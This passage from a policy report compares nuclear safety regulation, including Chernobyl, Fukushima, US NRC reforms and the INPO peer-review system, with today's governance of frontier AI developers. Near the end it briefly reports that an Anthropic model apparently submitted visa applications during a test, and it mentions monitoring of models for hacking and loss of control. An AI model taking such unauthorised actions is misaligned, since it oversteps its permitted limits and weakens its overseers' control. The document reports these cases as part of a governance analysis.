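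Designers already knew about one of the worst flaws. Operators stop a reactor by lowering control rods into its core. In this type, called the RBMK, the rods had graphite sections below them, so lowering them could briefly increase the power instead. Engineers noticed this in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania. The chief designer's organisation told other plants that it would limit how far operators could pull the rods out, but never did. An RBMK near Leningrad had also suffered a partial meltdown in 1975, and the authorities never gave the staff at Chernobyl a proper account of it.

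Secrecy was normal in this system. The reactor's design came from institutes linked to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made nuclear weapons, while a different ministry ran the Chernobyl plant. The country had no separate nuclear regulator until 1983, and the new regulator had neither the resources nor the authority to force a powerful ministry to redesign a reactor. It also answered to the same government that set the targets for building plants and producing electricity. Production took priority even on the day of the test, when the regional grid controller needed the plant's electricity. This delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift with little time to prepare.

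Soviet officials waited about 36 hours after the Chernobyl accident before they evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant. They announced the accident on the evening of 28 April 1986, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. At an IAEA meeting that August, Soviet experts put most of the blame on the staff running the reactor, and the agency's safety advisers largely accepted their account. In 1992, with more information, those advisers gave much greater weight to the design of the reactor, weak regulation and a general neglect of safety.

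It is hard to say how much state ownership contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union also lacked a free press, independent courts and a parliament that could challenge a ministry. France's state-owned EDF was running dozens of reactors in 1986 and has never had an accident on that scale.

### Japan before Fukushima

TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a private company listed on the stock exchange. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and other parts of the ministry, and some senior officials took jobs at power companies after retiring.

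The government received a clear warning in 2000, when an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric reported that TEPCO had hidden damage to its equipment. Officials gave his name to TEPCO, and the case took two years to become public. TEPCO then admitted that its staff had falsified inspection records, and its president and chairman resigned.

After the 2011 accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, created an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of the Science Council of Japan. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

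By 2006, TEPCO and Japan's nuclear safety agency both knew that a tsunami higher than the ground level of the Fukushima Daiichi plant could cut off all its power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for such a tsunami, but did not order it to do so. In the 1990s, officials had considered making plants prepare for a long loss of power, but they decided against it and asked the companies to help write the justification. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but did not give the agency that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

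The commission described a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the companies it regulates. TEPCO's engineers knew more than the officials who were supposed to check them. The power companies also lobbied against new safety rules, partly because they feared stricter rules would help people suing to close existing plants.

In the English version of the report, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a habit of obedience. That seems a weak explanation, because the AEC had behaved similarly in a very different country. Each regulator belonged to an organisation that wanted nuclear power to grow, and each found it easier to assume a safety problem would be solved than to delay a plant.

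### Ownership and independence

In 2012, Japan replaced its captured nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a much stricter body outside the economy ministry. That year the government also rescued TEPCO, until then a private operator, with public money and took control of it.

In April 2021 the new regulator barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of serious security failures. The ban lasted until December 2023, even though TEPCO needed the plant's income to help pay for the Fukushima accident. The shock of that accident probably explains some of this strictness, so Japan's experience does not show what the legal changes achieved on their own.

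France's nuclear regulator has also acted against a state-owned operator, without a disaster at home to prompt it. In September 2017 it ordered EDF, then more than four-fifths owned by the state, to shut down all four reactors at Tricastin because a strong earthquake could have broken a canal embankment and flooded the plant.

Who owns the nuclear operator does not determine whether the regulator is independent. The AEC and Japan's old agency both regulated mostly private companies, and both were still captured. State ownership adds a conflict of interest, but a government can limit it by giving the regulator its own legal powers, experts and budget, and by publishing the regulator's decisions.

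Most frontier AI developers are private, so the AEC and Japan are closer precedents for AI than Chernobyl. A government that believes it is in an AI race has much the same reason to regulate its developers leniently as the AEC had in the 1950s, and public ownership would not remove that reason.

### Executive Order 14300

The United States is reconsidering how separate a nuclear regulator should be from the promotion of nuclear power. On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order criticises the NRC for guarding against remote risks "instead of efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy" and requires the agency's mission to include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Trump cited the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told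 the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

The order instructs the NRC to:

- decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and on keeping an existing reactor running within a year
- reconsider its radiation limits
- cut staff, though the teams that license new reactors may grow
- reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires
- finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026.

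Supporters say that excessive procedure has held back a useful technology. According to the order, the government authorised 133 completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order also says that the NRC has little reason to hurry because it charges applicants by the hour. Licensing a new plant used to take several years, according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) adds that the country should depend less on foreign technology.

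The NRC is not the only explanation for the striking reactor figures. Walker and Wellock note that by 1986 power companies had not ordered a new plant since 1978 and were cancelling planned ones. The NRC therefore had no new plant applications to approve. It did give full-power operating licences to more than 40 reactors in the 1980s, most of which already had construction permits. Slow licensing may have discouraged orders, but so did the cost of reactors and the accident at Three Mile Island.

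The NRC has become faster. In its first year under the order, it approved construction of TerraPower's Natrium plant and renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in less than 12 months, as the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reported. POWER Magazine counted 18 licence renewals, covering about 17 gigawatts of capacity. The NRC (2026) promised "speed without sacrificing safety" in a press release, but it will take years to learn whether its faster decisions were as good as its earlier ones.

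Rewriting the rules has taken longer than planned. In March 2026 officials said they were on target for the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy that the work would continue "well into next year". The main proposal on reactor licensing is 553 pages long, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) projected the final version for late February 2027 and the new radiation rules for earlier that month.

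Radiation is the most technical part of the dispute. The NRC has long assumed that any dose carries some risk and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. It therefore tells plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are under the legal limit. In his order, Trump calls this approach unscientific and objects that it makes plants guard against radiation below natural levels. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) replies that nobody has a well-researched and tested alternative. The effects of very small doses are hard to measure, so the choice depends partly on how much caution people want when the evidence is unclear.

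Critics also worry about the NRC's independence. Another executive order, from February 2025, made independent agencies such as the NRC submit important new rules to the White House for review. Trump then dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency. Nieh rejected this and told Murphy that the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions and will not approve an unsafe plant.

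White House review can also cause delays. As of 1 September 2026, one major proposal on reactor licensing and oversight had been under review for 46 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

Two of the changes partly reverse the reforms that followed the AEC's mistakes. In 1957 Congress strengthened the advisory committee because the AEC had overridden its doubts about the Detroit reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC is now confining the committee to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. Narrowing the reviews may save time on familiar designs, and the Detroit reactor would probably still have qualified as novel. But the committee will have less chance to find problems in designs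 that everyone thinks they understand.

The other change lets companies applying for a commercial licence use test results from the military's demonstration reactors or those of the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's work of developing reactors. Trump wanted the NRC not to revisit risks that the department or the military had already dealt with. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their plant differs from the demonstration reactor. That is a sensible protection, provided the NRC keeps enough experts to check what applicants submit.

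AI is one of the reasons for the hurry. The order names it among the industries that nuclear energy could power, and Murphy lists data centres, electric vehicles and cryptocurrency mining as sources of rising demand. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators. They say the companies want another 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028, but a large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. They also see a possible conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear suppliers that will power their data centres. The order gives other reasons, such as competition with foreign rivals, so AI companies are unlikely to be the only cause. But if Guerra and Khlaaf are even partly right, AI developers have helped loosen another industry's safety rules before having a strong regulator of their own.

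Some supporters of nuclear power want faster licensing but share part of the critics' concern. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, said many of the proposals would make licensing more efficient but the NRC needed "guardrails" to protect health and the environment. She asked the agency to publish the commissioners' votes and the papers its staff send them. With those records, outsiders could see when the commissioners had overruled their own safety experts, something the governor of Michigan could not do in 1956.

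## How do nuclear operators police one another?

American power companies also inspect one another's reactors through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation in Atlanta that they founded in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which Jimmy Carter appointed, asked for strict government standards. But it warned that a company could meet them and still be unsafe, so the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". It called for independent evaluations of plants, which it thought the "recently created" INPO might carry out, and for a network to spread news of malfunctions quickly.

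Until then each company had behaved like an "island unto itself", officials told Rees in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of INPO. The accident convinced the companies that the worst-run among them could ruin the rest. People frightened by one reactor rarely consider who owns it, and regulators usually respond to an accident with new rules for every plant. "We sink or swim together", Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. The Fukushima accident later spurred Germany to close all its reactors, although the German companies had nothing to do with TEPCO, the plant's operator.

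The Price-Anderson Act, which limits nuclear operators' liability, also makes each of them contribute if a major accident at another operator's plant costs more than the private insurance covers. As the blogger Reddy notes, this gives every operator a stake in how safely the others work.

### An INPO evaluation

The best public description of INPO's methods comes from an inquiry into a different industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US commission on the oil spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. At the time INPO was evaluating 66 sites, with 104 reactors and 26 owners, once every two years. An evaluation took five to six weeks:

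1. **The team.** INPO assembles about 20 people. A third are its permanent inspectors and a third are on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months. The others come from power companies for this one evaluation, but never from the company under review.
2. **Preparation.** The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant.
3. **The visit.** For two weeks it watches people work. It tests control-room crews in a simulator and, if the timing allows, observes a reactor starting up or shutting down. It also examines training and how the staff deal with their own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it thinks they encourage box-ticking.
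4. **The report.** The team takes a week to write up its findings, and may spend another going through them with INPO's president. The plant's managers must reply with a plan for each problem.
5. **The grade.** INPO rates the site from 1, the best, to 5.
6. **The chief executives' meeting.** At a conference each November, INPO's president takes the chief executives of all the member companies into a private room and reveals every site's grade.

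About 40% of sites had a 1, the best rating, and nearly all the rest had a 2 or 3. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the other company heads on the spot. A 5 was supposed to mean a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the owners of sites with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

INPO shows a plant's results only to that plant's managers and the chief executives, and removes the plant's name before sharing lessons with the industry. But it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, and the two organisations meet four times a year.

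INPO still sends teams to plants, but it now relies more on continuous data. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, described the current system to Gallier (2026) in the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. Every plant reports the same measurements, and INPO sorts plants into four groups by how much attention they need. Just under 70% are in the group that needs the least, and INPO wants to raise that to 90% by 2030.

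INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, and every US company with a working nuclear plant belongs to it. Members pay according to the number of reactors they own. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, much of it for salaries that match the industry's. Those salaries spare INPO the recruitment problem that congressional staff in 1957 foresaw for a nuclear regulator. But the board that approves the budget consists mainly of chief executives whose plants INPO grades.

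### The insurer

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it depends on others to attach consequences to its grades. One of them is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. NEIL provides nearly all the property insurance for US nuclear power companies, according to the rating agency AM Best in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). NEIL's staff are allowed to read the grades at INPO's office, and NEIL charges less to insure sites with good grades.

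The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, sent its 2014 NEIL policy to the NRC, and the policy is now public (Clark, 2015, *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*). The owners paid $4.785 million for up to $1.5 billion of cover. If accidents at other members' plants left NEIL short of money, it could charge the owners up to ten times that premium, or $47.85 million.

NEIL has its own safety standards, and a "shall" in them has more force than one in an IAEA standard because NEIL can raise a plant's premium or suspend part of its cover if the plant does not comply. A company's policy also ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels its membership and the company fails to tell NEIL within five business days.

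A company that left INPO could keep its insurance if it told NEIL in time and showed how it would arrange equally good oversight. As of 2011 no company had tried to leave, and according to *Changing Business as Usual*, if one did, NEIL's board would soon discuss dropping its coverage. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, and a company that lost NEIL's coverage would have few other places to buy it.

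### Peach Bottom

INPO's most famous case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and owned jointly with other power companies. INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a detailed history in a letter to the company's directors in January 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf and commented that it raised "no new substantive issues".

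INPO found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive. It re-evaluated the plant early, in December 1985, and gave it a 5. Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low" and later complained that the managers had been defensive. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November 1986. That autumn, INPO improved the plant's grade from a 5 to a 4.

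The company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep on duty and told the company's managers, who took no effective action. The engineers then reported it to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987.

INPO pressed much harder after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 in September. The company at first refused to show INPO its internal investigation. In December an INPO manager finally read the interviews, in which people described a control room where everyone was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

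Pate's letter blamed the company's leaders, who had punished the operators but nobody at headquarters. He sent it to every director and asked the company to share it with NEIL, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

The episode made INPO's reputation. Pate's own chronology places the NRC's order after the reports of sleeping operators, which doesn't support the claim in *Changing Business as Usual* that INPO's concerns prompted it. Peach Bottom kept running for 15 months after INPO first gave it the lowest grade. INPO had found the right problems years earlier, but its private warnings achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. The company then needed the approval of people it had been ignoring, and INPO could help to force out the company's leaders.

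### Has INPO made plants safer?

INPO's supporters usually cite the impressive improvement in US reactors' record since Three Mile Island. Reactors were running about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s. They also had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. No US power reactor has had another meltdown.

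INPO's effect is hard to isolate because much else changed. The NRC rewrote many of its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, operators gained decades of experience with the same machines, and some of the worst plants closed. Running time also reflects profit as much as safety, and owners had good reasons to improve it without INPO's encouragement, especially once some states let power companies compete in the 1990s. Every US operator joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

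According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to model INPO's effect in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This is better evidence than the raw trend, though the model is only as reliable as its assumption about what would have happened without INPO.

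INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. The damage had developed over years, and neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both of being too trusting at some plants, and questions whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. This is hard to settle because INPO's grades are secret, so outsiders can't compare them with what later happened at each plant.

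INPO has probably helped. It spreads lessons that companies used to keep to themselves, and Peach Bottom shows that its evaluators could recognise a badly run plant early. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the improvement it caused.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied INPO by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. WANO has its main office in London and works through regional centres. Its members include private companies and state operators such as Rosatom and EDF. Like INPO, it organises confidential peer reviews and circulates reports of malfunctions. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, which covers plants in North America, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as well as some in China.

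WANO has the same motive as INPO but much less power to act on it. Each national regulator has authority only in its own country, so WANO has no counterpart to the NRC. No single insurer covers most of its members either. The head of a state-owned operator also answers to a government, which may care little what a foreign executive thinks of its reactors. TEPCO belonged to WANO for two decades before Fukushima, and its peers did not get the company to prepare for a large tsunami.

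Politics can also divide the members. Several companies moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of Russia's war in Ukraine, according to Place, and WANO is setting up another centre in Shanghai. WANO has survived the war, which is a point in its favour. State operators from rival countries will apparently keep sharing safety information, but they haven't given one another any power to punish.

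### The reactor start-ups

INPO is now having trouble recruiting new reactor companies in the US. The US Department of Energy chose nine companies for a pilot programme to get new kinds of reactor running quickly, with a target of 4 July 2026. In April only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, Camacho reported. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early for the company to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

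The hesitation is partly about cost. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that these companies will question anything that doesn't directly help them make money, and that newcomers have not seen how INPO's work improves reliability. Another reason is that INPO designed its methods for large conventional plants. When Gallier asked whether competition was an obstacle, Place said that each start-up has intellectual property in its design to protect. INPO has been offering them non-disclosure agreements.

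A start-up that applies for one of the standard NRC licences will have to deal with INPO anyway. The NRC requires operators with these licences to train their staff properly, and it largely leaves the checking to a board that INPO runs. Five members of the board decide each case, and three of them must come from outside the power companies.

The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified many of the agency's changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That argument is reasonable for companies that INPO evaluates, but it does not cover start-ups that stay out of INPO, and an accident at one of them would hurt every other nuclear company.

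### Would it work for AI companies?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that AI developers can learn from this history. It draws four lessons each from nuclear power and aviation, using incident statistics, case histories and experts' assessments. Based on these lessons, it makes five recommendations to AI industry groups, such as the developers' own Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. Its central claim is that voluntary programmes can apply companies' own expertise and money to new risks without burdening them too much. INPO's record supports that claim. But aviation and nuclear power both have strong regulators, so they show what voluntary programmes can add to regulation but provide little evidence of how such programmes perform without it.

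Frontier developers meet several of INPO's conditions. They are few enough for their chief executives to fit in one room, and they have plenty of money and most of the experts. They also share a reputation to some extent. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* of the damage that "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry.

The biggest difference between the nuclear and AI industries is competition. In 1979 most US power companies were regional monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices. When Three Mile Island shut down, other companies could not simply take its owner's customers, and a company lost no sales by helping a struggling neighbour. AI customers can switch to a rival quickly. A scandal that discredits one developer may therefore benefit the others, and they would all suffer only from an accident big enough to bring new laws or frighten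 the public away from AI in general. Trout describes the developers as in an existential race for market share. RAND likewise finds, in a report on AI security, that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation is enough.

Competition also makes companies protective of their secrets. Most members of an INPO team work for other power companies, which does little harm when everyone runs similar reactors and sells the same electricity. Under the same system, an AI developer would have to let its rivals' engineers study its newest model. Even in the nuclear industry, which invented this system, the reactor start-ups worry about their designs. An AI body could use only permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor, but it would lose some of the up-to-date knowledge that makes peer review valuable. It would also have to work faster than INPO did, because a developer can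 release several models in the two years between INPO evaluations.

The record of self-policing in more competitive industries is mixed. Chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, and executives of leading firms put pressure on those that lag behind. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. The commission's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

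The oil-spill commission thought an INPO for oil could work, but only with changes and alongside government regulation. Oil companies would need protection for their secrets and assurance that cooperating on safety would not break competition law. AI developers would probably need the same. The commission also insisted on keeping the new body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the oil industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that institute.

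AI has no equivalent of NEIL either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that commercial insurers were pulling back from AI in late 2025. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would like a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover the few major developers against catastrophe. He doubts that one will form unless the law requires such cover. NEIL was easier to start because a reactor accident destroys the owner's own expensive property. The worst AI accidents would mostly harm other people, and a developer has little reason to insure against that harm unless it expects to pay for the damage.

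The NRC is the hardest part of the system to replace. No US agency licenses frontier models, so an AI version of INPO would be in the same position as INPO at Peach Bottom in 1986. It could give a developer the lowest grade and write to its directors, but nobody could make the developer stop if they ignored it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. It leaves open whether an industry group with accredited laboratories or independent auditors would do better. Such a group could at least produce findings that outsiders trust, though someone else would still need the power to act on them.

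## Who sets the rules for AI developers today?

Frontier AI developers write their own safety rules, but they also have to obey some laws, the most important of which are in the European Union, California and China. Of the three, only China requires a company to register a model with officials before offering it to the public, and the officials mainly check the model's answers for forbidden content.

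### The companies' own frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions the company would then take. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would each publish one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out in detail who makes which decisions. It defines its thresholds by what models can do rather than by test scores. Anthropic would cross one threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Another covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whose help a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

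Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose any change to a threshold to the board of directors. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors, and then decides. On 26 May 2026 the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The revision may well have been an improvement, but no government had to agree to it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, while the IAEA needs at least 32 months for one safety standard.

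The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also approve a risk report, decide whether to deploy the model, and then tell the board and the trust. Deployment needs the approval of the board and the trust only if the case for it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Managers of a nuclear plant also decide when to start a reactor, but under a licence that the regulator can suspend.

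Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The company must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report has had so much removed that readers cannot judge it. The trust can also ask for a review and must approve the reviewers, who may publish their disagreements but cannot delay a release. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

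The company also judges whether its model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold, but it admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

If Anthropic breaks its policy, the consequences are mostly internal. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, the company investigates, and the board gets an update every quarter. Anthropic may tell the public about a serious case but doesn't have to. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month limit. It thought the delay had made the tests better, and its new policy allowed six months between rounds. The company deserves credit for reporting such a small lapse, but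 a nuclear power company that missed an inspection date could not extend the deadline itself.

Competition also weakens these promises. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it fears that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can now signal in a risk report that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still go ahead with its own model.

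Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. That is much of what a nuclear regulator does. Anthropic's position is partly self-interested, since a developer benefits from rules that bind its rivals. But the argument is sound, because one company cannot afford to follow a costly rule for long if its competitors ignore it.

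### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for biological risks, and it helps fund safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

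INPO, the US nuclear operators' body, also shares such information, but it inspects and grades its members as well, which the Forum does not do. Employees of member companies write the Forum's reports, and a member that ignores a report faces no penalty.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked parts of the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported that he signed a version soon afterwards without a ceremony. The order lets developers give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking, but gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier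 Models*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's two-page text, which has four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the companies agreed on at a meeting with the administration on 3 December.

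| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they hack into other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
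| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The last deadline is the least firm, because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

All of this remains voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Each company hires its own auditor and writes its own internal standards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

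Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people compare it with. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Wheeler (2026), a former chair of a US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, supports outside audits but notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to do them or what makes an auditor independent. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

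The accord improves on company frameworks in one way. A company's board and auditor should now see evidence its managers might prefer to withhold. INPO goes further because it picks its own inspection teams.

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should deal with AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risks and was planning a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

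Earlier that week, the task force had told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late reports. The companies held no licence that the task force could suspend, so the warning depended on their wish to stay on good terms with the government. That wish may be strong, since the government is also a large customer, but it does not bind every developer equally, as a rule would.

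### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed binding law for frontier developers. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data.

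Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. The developer also has to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and hacking.

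These duties are broad, like the IAEA's requirements for reactors, and a Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the Code in about ten months, with comments from roughly a thousand companies, researchers and other participants. They finished in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

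Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework and sends the AI Office a report on each new model. It must consider four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer normally has to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one it has already assessed or it cannot find anyone qualified. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model.

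Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does, so the Code has a similar status to the IAEA's Guides. But the Code leaves one large decision to developers, who define the levels of risk they will accept, although the AI Office can challenge their reasoning.

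The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use its powers, especially against American companies.

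The EU's AI Office has much of the authority that a nuclear regulator has after a plant opens, but it does not license models before release, so a developer can release a model first and dispute any objections later. The EU AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally in California.

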